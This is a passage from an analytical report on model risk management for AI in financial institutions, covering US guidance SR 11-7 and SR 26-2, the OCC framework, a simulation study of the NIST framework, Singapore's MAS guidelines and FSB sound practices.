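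Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, tried to apply these elements to generative AI. They work at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but write in their own names. One of their examples is a tool that summarises customers' phone calls to help resolve complaints. Suppose a bank builds such a tool on a language model from an outside supplier.

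Validators check conceptual soundness by reviewing a model's design and data, as in the earlier loan example, and by changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. The bank with the complaints tool made few of the design choices, and its supplier shares little about the model's development. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of such a large set of training data. They suggest reviewing the published research on the supplier's model, then examining what the bank did choose, such as the prompt and the settings. Validators can still test altered inputs by swapping words for synonyms or adding spelling mistakes, then checking that the summary means the same.

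Comparison with a simpler method also works well for generative AI. A program that only copies key sentences from the transcript cannot invent a sentence. If it serves the complaints team nearly as well as a generative tool, the bank has little reason to accept the generative tool's extra risk.

Outcomes analysis compares what a model predicted with what happened. No later event reveals the errors in summaries such as the advice firm's, so somebody has to grade them against the call transcripts for completeness and accuracy. Human grading is expensive, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect banks to rely partly on automatic scores, including those from a second language model acting as a judge. They insist on checking the judge's scores against human grades, which takes more work than it may seem.

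For example, a judge flags 200 of 5,000 summaries, or 4%, as seriously wrong. People then grade a random 400 of the 5,000 and find 12 bad ones. The judge had flagged eight of those 12 and about 2% of the good ones. Its detection rate is therefore 67%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 90%. Across that range, the judge's 200 flags imply an error rate between 2.3% and 6.1%. The 400 human grades alone give a range of 1.6% to 5.2%, which is about as precise, so the thousands of automatic scores add almost nothing to the bank's estimate of the error rate. They are more useful for comparing two versions of the tool cheaply, provided the judge is equally good at spotting each version's mistakes.

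Another automatic check has the model summarise the same call several times and looks for disagreements, on the theory that invented details vary between attempts. The check misses any error that the model makes every time.

Ongoing monitoring depends on the bank controlling the model. Under SR 11-7, only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change. A supplier can update its language model outside these controls unless the contract prevents it.

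SR 11-7 contained one monitoring idea that suits language models and deserves more use. Banks were to track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or alter a model's output, and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model needs work. With the complaints tool, every correction to a summary is an override. A bank that logged these corrections could count the errors its reviewers catch, a figure McGee did not report for any of his firms. A low count could mean either that the summaries are good or that reviewers are not reading them carefully.

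The OCC required independent challenge, which meant that validators needed the right incentives, enough competence, and the influence to get a model changed, as well as separate reporting lines. It suggested looking for cases in which validation had led to changes. Validators of a supplier's model can restrict the bank's use of it or reject it, but they can rarely get it changed. They may also have less independent evidence than their separate reporting lines suggest. If the judge model and the summariser come from the same supplier, they may share blind spots, in which case the judge will approve errors it would have made itself.

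A bank can apply all of SR 11-7 to a language model in some form, but at a higher cost and with weaker results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the tests but report no results from running them on a bank's tools, so their paper shows only that someone can write such a programme.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three elements of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but relaxes much of the guidance around them.

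| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | If validation was not feasible, for instance for lack of data, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with limits or closer monitoring |
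| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model | People independent enough to stay objective; rigour counts for more than structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The new approach ties effort to materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on its output) with its purpose. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only list it, monitor its performance and note what would make it material. SR 11-7 also scaled validation to materiality, but it set a minimum of one review a year. The new guidance can still apply to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does unusual business.

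The agencies also said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model therefore has to argue that using it is unsafe, not just that the bank departed from the guidance.

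In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

This boundary depends on the technology rather than the decision, which could produce odd results. If a bank scores card payments for fraud with an ordinary machine learning model, the guidance applies. If the bank replaces that model with a language model that reads the payment details and returns a score, the guidance arguably stops applying, even though the bank uses the new score to block the same payments and the score is harder to explain.

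In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) read the exclusion as an opening for consultation rather than a retreat. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the request was still only planned on 9 July, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since.

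The OCC closed part of the gap in November, when it published its framework for examiners. The OCC says the framework applies mostly to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. Its sixteen components range from permitted uses to internal audit and include model risk management. Morrison Foerster explains that banks may adapt the principles of model risk management to systems that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating. The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight that interviewees often treated as one. A human in the loop approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop watches the system and must be able to intervene in practice.

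### Model risk or enterprise risk

Banks disagree about which part of the organisation should be in charge of AI risk. *Banks split over AI risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that they generally treat AI either as a model risk for specialist teams to manage or as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee. Model teams are currently in charge of AI risk.

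Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a bank's chatbot, and the chatbot then starts quoting an overdraft fee that the bank has abolished. What happens next would typically depend on the choice of camp, though arrangements vary from bank to bank.

| | Managed as model risk | Managed as enterprise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The business unit that uses the chatbot | A senior executive |
| Who examines it | Model validators | Staff from legal, purchasing, security and other departments |
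| What triggers escalation | The error rate passes a limit | The possible effect on customers, the law or the bank's plans |
| Where the problem goes | The model risk committee | The executive risk committee, then the board |
| Powers | Restrict or withdraw the chatbot | Also order refunds or renegotiate the contract |
| Likely blind spot | Problems that are not about the model's accuracy | Errors that nobody measured |

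The model team would probably find the wrong fee sooner because it tests the chatbot's answers. But it may have no authority over refunds and may not know how the contract deals with updates. The executive committee can act on both, but it might see the chatbot only as one line in a quarterly report, and the status on that line could stay green until customers complain.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, writing about generative AI from the validators' perspective, count invented facts, bias and poor explanations as model risks, but class legal, supplier, technology, cyber security and staffing problems as non-model risks. Their proposed procedure starts with an assessment by several independent risk bodies, so the model team cannot carry it out alone.

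SR 26-2 somewhat weakened the model teams' claim. Before April, a head of model risk could argue that the regulators' guidance on models covered language models. They can no longer argue this, and the team may find it harder to get staff and budget for testing such tools. However, the OCC's framework does not assign the subject to the other camp. Banks need not set a separate risk appetite for AI, which is the amount of AI risk the board is willing to accept. Morrison Foerster adds that a board may still set one, name accountable executives and require approval at set stages of a system's life.

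The two camps are easier to reconcile than the article's title suggests, because measuring errors and deciding what to do about them are different jobs. A bank could have its model team measure errors and its executives decide how to respond. It would then need a rule for which results to report to executives and how quickly, such as telling the responsible executive within a day if more than 1% of sampled answers about fees are wrong. Without such a rule, oversight can fail whether the model team or executives are in charge.

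### Whether the agencies were right to exclude it

The best argument for excluding generative AI is that it changes too fast for a fixed framework. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets the agencies' decision this way. SR 11-7 stood for 15 years, and rules written for chatbots in 2023 would have barely covered agents that make payments. The old tests also fit language models poorly. If the agencies had applied them, banks would have had to back-test a tool that doesn't make predictions, and many would have produced a back-test in name only.

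But fast change is a reason to revise guidance often. The OCC calls its November framework a living document and plans to update it regularly. The agencies could have taken the same approach in April.

The agencies also excluded generative AI from more of the guidance than the poor fit required. Only part of SR 26-2 concerns statistical testing. It also covers keeping an inventory of models, naming who is responsible for each stage, keeping documentation, and learning how a vendor's product works, all of which apply to a language model as written. The agencies could have exempted generative AI from the validation section alone. Singapore's regulator included generative AI in its own guidance.

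Meanwhile, regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites a Reuters report from June. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners had tools they could use without new rules. That may be true, but banks would prefer to know in advance which tools examiners will use. The November framework helps because it is public, but the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports.

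American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. As evidence, it cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The figure is less alarming than it looks, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and it does not show how many lawsuits arose from poor risk management at banks.

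State officials have begun to address what the federal guidance leaves out. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. States supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of those are presumably small, so the state guidance may reach banks below the $30 billion line in SR 26-2. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI. A bank that operates across the country could have to follow more documents than if the federal agencies had written one.

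Including generative AI in SR 26-2 would have changed less legally than either side implies, because examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance even on the models it covers. This weakening of the guidance could matter more than the exclusion of generative AI, since it affects every credit model in the country. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has made a related complaint about other recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

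On balance, the agencies were right not to extend the 2011 tests to language models, but they had no good reason to leave out ownership, inventories and supplier checks. Their delay in asking for information makes the omission harder to defend, because the exclusion can be justified as a pause for consultation only if the consultation takes place.

### A stress test of the NIST framework

A US bank that wants written guidance on generative AI can turn to NIST's voluntary framework. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (July 2026), Simons and Broniatowski asked why organisations that know this framework so often fail to implement it. They suspected that staff could follow it within their own jobs, but that the results did not reach anyone with the power to act on them.

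No people took part in the test. Simons and Broniatowski had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, play staff at a consumer lender. They gave it the framework's text, a role and a problem, and asked it which parts of the framework it would use, who had authority, how its response would affect risk and what limits it faced. They varied three things:

- **Role:** an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system
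- **AI system:** a machine learning model that scores loan applicants, or a language model "copilot" that helps underwriters (the staff who decide on loans)
- **Problem:** a borderline refusal with a weak justification (case A), an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group (case B), or staff drifting from the approved way of working and relying too much on the AI (case C)

This makes 24 combinations. The model generated five responses to each, 120 in total, and a language model then scored every response against a fixed set of criteria.

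The criteria separate activity, such as producing a dashboard or a policy, from results. To have *governance value*, work must help the organisation see, decide about or correct a problem. *Risk reduction* also requires a concrete mechanism that makes harm less likely or less severe. Two further measures try to explain the difference between activity and results. Governance translatability measures whether work can be passed between levels of the organisation. Its score is the lowest of four component scores, so a clear list of responsibilities cannot make up for a missing link to authority. Structural fit measures whether the framework matches the system as people use it, including whether those in charge can reach the causes of harm and the means of correcting it.

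In an invented example of translation between levels, the owner of the copilot notices that underwriters accept 95% of its draft explanations unchanged and puts this figure on a dashboard. An executive who sees it cannot tell whether it is good. The owner then checks 200 refusals and finds 14 in which the explanation does not match the applicant's file. With 3,000 refusals a month, about 210 people may be getting the wrong reason for being turned down, and US lenders are legally required to state that reason accurately. The executive can act on this by suspending the drafting feature, and the order then has to reach the owner, who carries it out.

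All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks for that role, and identifying who was responsible for what. Scores on the other criteria differed sharply between roles.

| Responses with full marks, out of 30 per role | Enterprise executive | Line executive | Middle manager | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, local use and responsibilities | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
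| Useful to another level | 30 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| Connected to authority | 30 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Governance value | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski interpret their results to mean that executives hold the authority while the people who would notice a problem first work below them, not that executives reason better. They also point out that governance translatability and governance value rose and fell together, so the two are not separate findings.

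The type of AI system made little difference to governance value, which 27 of 60 responses achieved for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the copilot. It made more difference to risk reduction, which 17 responses achieved for the scoring model and 5 for the copilot.

| Out of 20 responses | Full structural fit | Governance value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weak refusal | 20 | 8 | 6 |
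| Scoring model, disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model, drift | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot, weak refusal | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot, drift | 16 | 7 | 0 |

The scoring model has familiar parts that can be adjusted, such as a threshold or a list of reasons for refusal. The copilot's risk depends on how underwriters use it, since even an accurate tool can do harm if they stop reading the files. Drift was the most difficult case for the copilot. Most responses described the system well, but none got full marks for reducing the risk. Disparity produced the most governance value with both systems, perhaps because fair-lending law already gives everyone in a bank a reason to take it seriously.

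### What simulated staff can show

The study's p-values for the differences between roles are below one in a million. They show that GPT-5.5 writes differently when told that it is an executive, but they are not evidence of how real executives behave, because all 120 responses were sampled from one model rather than collected from 120 lenders. Simons and Broniatowski accept this limit and confine their statistical claims to the scored outputs.

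Some of the result also follows from the set-up. The criteria reward a response for connecting a problem to someone with authority. An executive already has that authority, while a system owner has to describe more steps to reach it and earn the same score. The criteria for structural fit also penalise risks that arise from people's reliance on a tool, and the copilot was chosen as an example of such a tool. The scorer knew which role and system each response concerned. It had instructions not to score by expected patterns, but nobody removed the labels or reported checking its scores against a human's.

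A more basic omission is the lack of a comparison group that received the same problems without the framework. The results therefore cannot show whether NIST's text helped, hindered or made no difference. Middle managers might have scored 6 out of 30 with any document or with none.

Simons and Broniatowski argue that their test is conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what in the organisation, whereas real staff would know less and should do worse. Their point about knowledge is plausible, but real middle managers can also telephone the executive, learn from a rejected proposal and try again, which a single written answer does not capture.

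The study is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses, and its main hypothesis fits some evidence from real firms. McGee's developer at Firm C had to explain complex models to the committee that oversaw them. ASIC found a lender that kept using a credit model for several months after a senior committee had received a report on its faults. The lender's case suggests that reporting a problem to someone with authority may not be enough. The simulation was unlikely to reveal this because it ended before anyone had to carry out a decision.

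Simons and Broniatowski want to repeat the test with people or whole teams, in other industries and with several scorers. A bank could run its own version now. It could give its system owners and executives the same three problems, half of them with the NIST framework and half without, and have scorers judge the answers without knowing which were written with the framework. Better still, it could check how long an already reported fault took to reach someone who could fix it, and whether that person did.

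## How firms' practices became guidance in Singapore and at the Financial Stability Board

The October 2026 guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, apply to all kinds of AI, including the generative and agentic AI that US bank regulators left out of their 2026 guidance. They cover every financial institution in Singapore, including payment firms. MAS began by looking at what some large banks were already doing, so the guidelines are an example of how a regulator turns a few firms' practices into advice for all firms.

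### From a review of banks to guidelines for everyone

In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. That December it published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which describes the good practices it found. These included independent validation or peer review before launch, depending on the risk, and monitoring afterwards, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*. MAS reviewed only banks, but it said in the paper that the practices should apply to other financial institutions, according to K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

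The draft guidelines built on this review and on discussions with financial firms, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS then wrote a toolkit with a group of companies. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes the group.

| Date | What MAS did | Whose practices or views it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Reviewed AI model risk management | Selected major banks |
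| 5 December 2024 | Published good practices | The same banks |
| 13 November 2025 | Published draft guidelines | The 2024 review and discussions with firms |
| 20 March 2026 | Published the toolkit | 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners |
| 7 October 2026 | Issued the final guidelines | Replies to the draft |

The review also seems to have shaped the draft's structure. The 2024 paper has chapters on oversight, on systems for managing risk (identifying AI, listing it and assessing its materiality) and on development and deployment. *From principles to practice*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells, covers the same three subjects in the same order, followed by a fourth on whether a firm's staff and technology are good enough.

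Third-party AI became much more prominent in the final guidelines. It took up about one page of the roughly fifty-page 2024 paper, but it is one of the four key expectations listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms must answer for the AI in their services even if another company developed or operates it. Supplier risk matters more in guidance that covers all financial institutions, because a small broker may get all its AI from suppliers.

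The final text also gives firms longer to prepare. Linklaters reported that the draft proposed 12 months for all the expectations. Under the final text, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, and a timeline by Digital Policy Alert give these dates.

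This order makes sense because a firm must list and assess its AI systems before it can match its controls to the risk of each one. But a firm may know that a system is high-risk up to a year before MAS expects it to have the right controls. A lender that discovers in November 2027 that a credit model was badly tested would be unwise to wait until the following October to test it properly.

Hogan Lovells described the draft as non-binding but thought it made MAS more likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections.

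### What MAS asks firms to do

The board and senior management are the first to take responsibility, by setting the firm's risk appetite for AI and the policies that follow from it. An insurer's board might decide, for example, that no AI system may refuse a claim without a person's approval. The firm then has to find out where it uses AI and keep an inventory. It assesses the materiality of each use by considering the impact if the system fails, the system's complexity, and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance depends on how autonomous the system is and how much people oversee it.

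Hogan Lovells describes these as factors to consider, not as a formula, and how a firm combines them can change the level of review. Suppose the insurer scores each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the average. A simple model that recommends which claims to refuse gets 5 for impact, 2 for complexity and 2 for reliance. A chatbot that tells customers the opening hours gets 1, 4 and 4. Both average 3, so both get the same level of review, although only the first could lead the insurer to refuse a valid claim. The two would be treated differently if the insurer gave a full review to any use that scores 5 for impact.

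The assessment determines how strict the controls should be from the system's first proposal to its retirement. The draft covers data, explanations, human oversight, suppliers, testing and security. Under the draft, firms should also keep records that let an independent reviewer understand a system and potentially reproduce its results. Reproducing the results may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn the version of the language model the firm used. But if the firm kept its prompts, settings and outputs, a reviewer could at least see what happened.

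The last area, capability, covers recruitment, training and the resilience of the firm's technology. Many of the risk and audit teams that APRA reviewed in Australia lacked the skills to assess AI. Hiring and training take longer than writing a policy, which is a good reason for the later deadline.

The toolkit explains how to put all this into practice. It came out of Project MindForge, a programme that MAS set up with the industry in 2023. Its main handbook has 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices, and a supplement presents case studies of what financial firms did and learned, according to FF News. A separate handbook for executives is meant for firms at different levels of AI maturity, Linklaters says. Fintech News Singapore describes a MindForge template called an AI card, which firms can use with vendors of the AI they buy.

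Singapore's banking association published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI four days after the toolkit, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Banks received two handbooks in one week, more than six months before the final guidelines that the first was meant to support.

### How banks' AI inventories became general advice

AI inventories are a clear example of how a bank's own practice becomes general advice. MAS devoted a chapter to them in its 2024 review and asked all firms to keep one in its draft. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, then brought them to an international audience. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation on twelve practices for financial firms, set out in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence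 (AI)* (2026).

Four of the twelve concern the whole organisation: direction from the board, clear responsibilities, a risk framework that includes AI, and the ability to adapt. Six concern individual uses of AI: assessing materiality and risk, selecting a model, managing data, explaining outputs, checking performance, and human oversight. The last two cover cyber security and suppliers.

The FSB drew the practices from its own earlier work, from other standard-setters and national authorities, and from contributions by financial firms and their technology vendors. It does not say in its introduction how many firms contributed or how it chose among their practices. Its wording can also make recommendations look like findings about what firms already do, as in "Financial institutions define clear roles and responsibilities."

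The FSB gives more detail about inventories in a case study. Some large international banks use dedicated software to keep one inventory for the whole organisation. The inventory may record each system's purpose, scope, materiality rating, dependencies, approvals and the people responsible for it. The software may also track approvals automatically and show which models depend on each other. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets.

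AI agents need extra documentation, and banks have recorded the tools an agent can use, its components and the guardrails that apply to it. Some banks reuse the same agent for several purposes and track risks for the agent as a whole as well as for each use. The more mature of these banks "certify" an agent by reviewing it and approving it for use within set limits.

Suppose six departments in a bank use the same agent to extract figures from documents. If the inventory lists only uses, it has six entries. When the lending team discovers that the agent misreads handwritten amounts, somebody has to work out which other entries refer to the same agent, perhaps under another name. If the inventory has one entry for the agent with a list of its users, the bank can warn all six departments that day.

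Certification also helps when a seventh department wants the agent to email customers. The bank certified the agent only to read documents, so the request needs a new review. However, a certificate can make a bank overconfident. An agent that reads printed payslips accurately may do badly with photographs of crumpled receipts, even though the certificate covers both.

The FSB kept some of the banks' practices in its general advice on documentation and left out others.

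| What some banks do | What the FSB advises firms in general |
|---|---|
| Record purpose, scope, materiality, dependencies and responsible people | Record much the same, and possibly data sources, affected customers, test findings and information from suppliers |
| Run the inventory on dedicated software | Build on existing model or supplier registers if convenient |
| Record each agent's tools, components and guardrails | Keep fuller records and logs for agents where appropriate |
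| Certify agents for defined uses | Mentioned only in the case study |

This editing is sensible, because a firm with five AI tools can list them in a spreadsheet, and it is too early to ask everyone to certify agents when few banks have tried it. But the FSB doesn't report whether the banks' inventories were complete, and ASIC found gaps in one Australian firm's compulsory register. Software that reminds staff to update their entries doesn't help with models that nobody entered. Banks could look for these by comparing the inventory with suppliers' invoices and network records.

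MAS, MindForge and the FSB all advise firms to keep inventories, but their agreement adds little to the case for doing so because their documents are closely connected. The FSB cites the MindForge handbook and a 2024 MAS publication, most likely the review of banks, and devotes part of a case study to MindForge. Some banks could have contributed to all three documents.

### A loan-warning model and a fraud agent

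The FSB's other case studies include figures on results, which need careful reading. At one large regional bank, machine learning models look for early signs of cash-flow trouble in small businesses. In 2022 the models identified more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The bank contacted the businesses at risk and explored solutions such as new repayment schedules. More than 80% of the borrowers it had identified avoided default.

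The 95% figure doesn't measure false alarms, and the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. Suppose the bank has 10,000 borrowers, of whom 200 will default without help. The models flag 190 of those 200 (95%), along with 8% of the other 9,800, or 784. About 80% of the 974 flagged borrowers would never have defaulted, so the bank could report the same success rate even if its help had no effect. The bank may well have saved many businesses, but to find out it would need to compare the borrowers it contacted with similar ones it did not.

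In the second case, staff at a large international bank spent three months building an agent to help fight fraud. The bank's systems already monitored more than 80 million signals a day. The agent looks for new fraud patterns, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts must approve each rule before the bank uses it. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same period in 2026.

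Some of that fall may have other causes, such as the thousands of fraud warnings the bank sends customers each day, or criminals changing their targets. The FSB does not report how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked, and blocking such payments is the main harm from overly strict rules.

The division of work in this case is still a useful model for other firms. Analysts can't check the millions of payments the bank processes each day, but they can check a much smaller number of rules. Each approval matters more, because one bad rule could block thousands of customers. It would help to know how many of the agent's proposals the analysts rejected or changed. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that can weaken oversight.

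Firms that offer examples to an international body are likely to choose successful ones. The FSB's chapters on AI use and organisation-wide governance contain eight case studies, and none is about an AI system that failed or that a firm withdrew. Other firms would probably learn more about managing risk from a case about a fraud rule that went wrong, and how the bank noticed, than from another case reporting a percentage saving.

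### Scaling guidance to size and risk

Both MAS and the FSB expect firms to adopt different practices, so neither tries to remove all the divergence between them.

| | MAS guidelines | FSB sound practices |
|---|---|---|
| Asked of everyone | At least basic policies on AI; accountability for AI from suppliers | Nothing binding, but the FSB strongly encourages boards to refer to the practices |
| Scaled | The full framework if AI is part of a business process; stricter controls for more material uses | Most practices, according to the firm's size, complexity and connections and to the risk of each use |
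| Left open | What further guidance AI agents need | Whether to run AI governance centrally; which uses to prohibit; whether to build or buy |

The entry for MAS on basic policies comes from the draft. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, a firm needs a framework covering all four areas if AI is an integrated part of a business process. Otherwise, it may adopt basic policies that suit how much it uses AI. This spares a small firm much work, but the firm may not notice when it starts to need the full framework. An adviser who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter has not made AI part of a process. If all the advisers come to rely on the chatbot for letters that recommend pensions, the firm probably has, possibly without a launch meeting or purchase that would have prompted a review.

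The FSB deals with this by asking firms to reassess a use at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a decision to extend it to critical operations. It also distinguishes a use's materiality, which is its importance to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties, from its risk, which is the harm it could cause. Firms easily confuse the two. An agent that files old letters is hardly material, because staff could do the filing by hand, but it is a high risk if it can read and delete every customer record. Firms should assess that risk before and after controls. In this case, removing the agent's permission to delete would remove much of the danger without making the filing less useful.

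Scaling by firm size is harder to justify than scaling by risk. Scaling by size makes sense for the FSB because its main concern is financial stability, which a small lender's failure seldom threatens. But a faulty credit model harms a person it wrongly turns down as much at a small lender as at a large one.

The work needed to get good evidence also doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm. Suppose a bank makes 500,000 loan decisions a year and estimates its model's error rate by checking 400 of them at random. A lender that makes 5,000 decisions would have to check about 370 for an equally precise estimate, or 7.4% of its decisions, compared with 0.08% for the bank. If the lender checked only 0.08%, it would look at four decisions and learn almost nothing. Small lenders that use the same supplier's model could share test results, as small hospitals might.

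Independent review raises a similar problem. Most of the FSB's advice on governance is flexible, but the FSB calls it "essential" that audit, risk management, evaluation and testing remain separate from the development team. A firm with one data scientist cannot arrange that internally. The good practices from the 2024 MAS review are easier to adapt to a small firm because they allow either peer review or independent validation, depending on the risk. A colleague from another team could review a low-risk tool, and the firm could pay an outside validator for the one model that decides loans.

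### What remains open

The FSB says firms may manage AI centrally, leave it to business units or combine the two. ASIC's 2024 review, by contrast, ranked "strategic and centralised" as the most developed of its three types of governance. In one of the FSB's cases, a global bank found that decentralised development had limits as its use of AI grew, so it set up a central AI group that reports to the chief executive. That is a reasonable choice for a bank with tens of thousands of staff using AI tools, but it doesn't show that a small insurer needs a central group.

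Firms also differ in what they want from AI. Some large financial groups are redesigning whole processes around AI, and have sent directors to master classes and staff to AI boot camps. Others add AI to existing processes, restrict staff to specified tools and teach everyone the basics. The FSB accepts both approaches without ranking them. The second probably suits the many firms that have neither the money nor any particular reason to rebuild their operations.

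AI agents are the largest open question for MAS. The guidelines already cover them, but Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. MAS has been working with firms on safeguards for agents since at least July, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). It is therefore following much the same sequence as before, learning first from the firms that use the technology most and then asking what all firms should do.

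Guidance based on firms' practices benefits from their knowledge of which safeguards they can build. But safeguards that suit those firms could become the expectation for firms with different problems. A large bank that builds its own agents can limit which tools each agent may use. A small firm that rents an agent has only the settings the supplier offers, so guidance on what to demand in the contract would be more useful to it. The FSB also warns that people cannot realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. Further guidance will have to address this, because many firms' present controls depend on a person checking the output.

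### Who was consulted and who was missing

Large firms had the most influence in Singapore. MAS studied major banks in 2024, and its announcement of the toolkit described the 24 partners as "leading" companies. It mentions banks, insurers and capital market firms but not payment firms, though some of the other partners could be payment firms. All four types of firm have to consider the guidelines.

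Consulting and technology companies also took part in MindForge. They know what information a supplier can realistically provide, which is useful for something like the AI card. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because suppliers want to avoid demanding questions from every customer, and consultants earn money by helping firms follow guidance.

The public consultation on the draft ran for eleven weeks. Tan quotes MAS's statement that respondents expressed "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. This is not surprising, since the approach lets firms choose their own methods and they seldom object to that. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms, also strongly supported MAS's aims in its reply. Trade associations can speak for small members that have no time to reply themselves, but larger members usually have more staff to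 work on the association's reply.

The FSB allowed six weeks for responses, until 22 July. Its sample of firms is also weighted towards banks. Of the eight case studies in the first two chapters, five are about banks, one is about an insurer, one compares financial groups and other institutions, and one describes regulators' programmes. The FSB asked respondents for more cases, "particularly for nonbanks".

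Its seven questions cover, among other things, whether the practices are clear, comprehensive and flexible, and whether the case studies offer insights firms can act on. It did not request evidence that the practices work, so a firm could answer yes on all these points even if a practice had never prevented a loss.

Customers could reply to either consultation, but neither MAS nor the FSB names them among those who helped develop the guidance. Someone who has tried to challenge a lender's automated refusal would know whether the explanation was useful, while the lender may not know. The FSB's case studies also include no firms that adopted a practice and later dropped it. If a small insurer gave up its AI inventory because nobody kept it up to date, its account would help other small firms more than a description of a large bank's software.

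## What larger samples show

The guidance from Singapore and the FSB drew mostly on large firms, and few of the interview studies included more than about 40 people. Larger samples could show whether these findings hold more widely, although in some of these samples respondents gave opinions about organisations other than their own.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports on an expert panel that the magazine and the consultancy BCG convened in 2024. They asked the panel whether organisations were "sufficiently expanding risk management capabilities" to deal with AI, and 62% disagreed. The experts blamed the speed of the technology, uncertainty about the risks and the limits of regulation. Like the scholars in McGee's review, they were also split over whether AI risks are new. Shilpa Prasad of LG Nova considered them unique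 in many ways, while David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation thought most were not specific to AI. Because the organisers chose the panel, the 62% figure measures doubt among informed people and can't be used to estimate how many organisations were unprepared.

More recent opinion is no more favourable. BCG, which sells advice on the subject, now thinks many companies with responsible AI programmes are "chasing the label, not the substance". ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), which describes a poll of more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy, reports limited human oversight of AI decisions. McGee, however, found oversight at every firm in his study that used AI. The two findings could both be right if firms review the outputs of their approved models but give little attention to the AI tools staff use every day.

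### A review of 161 studies

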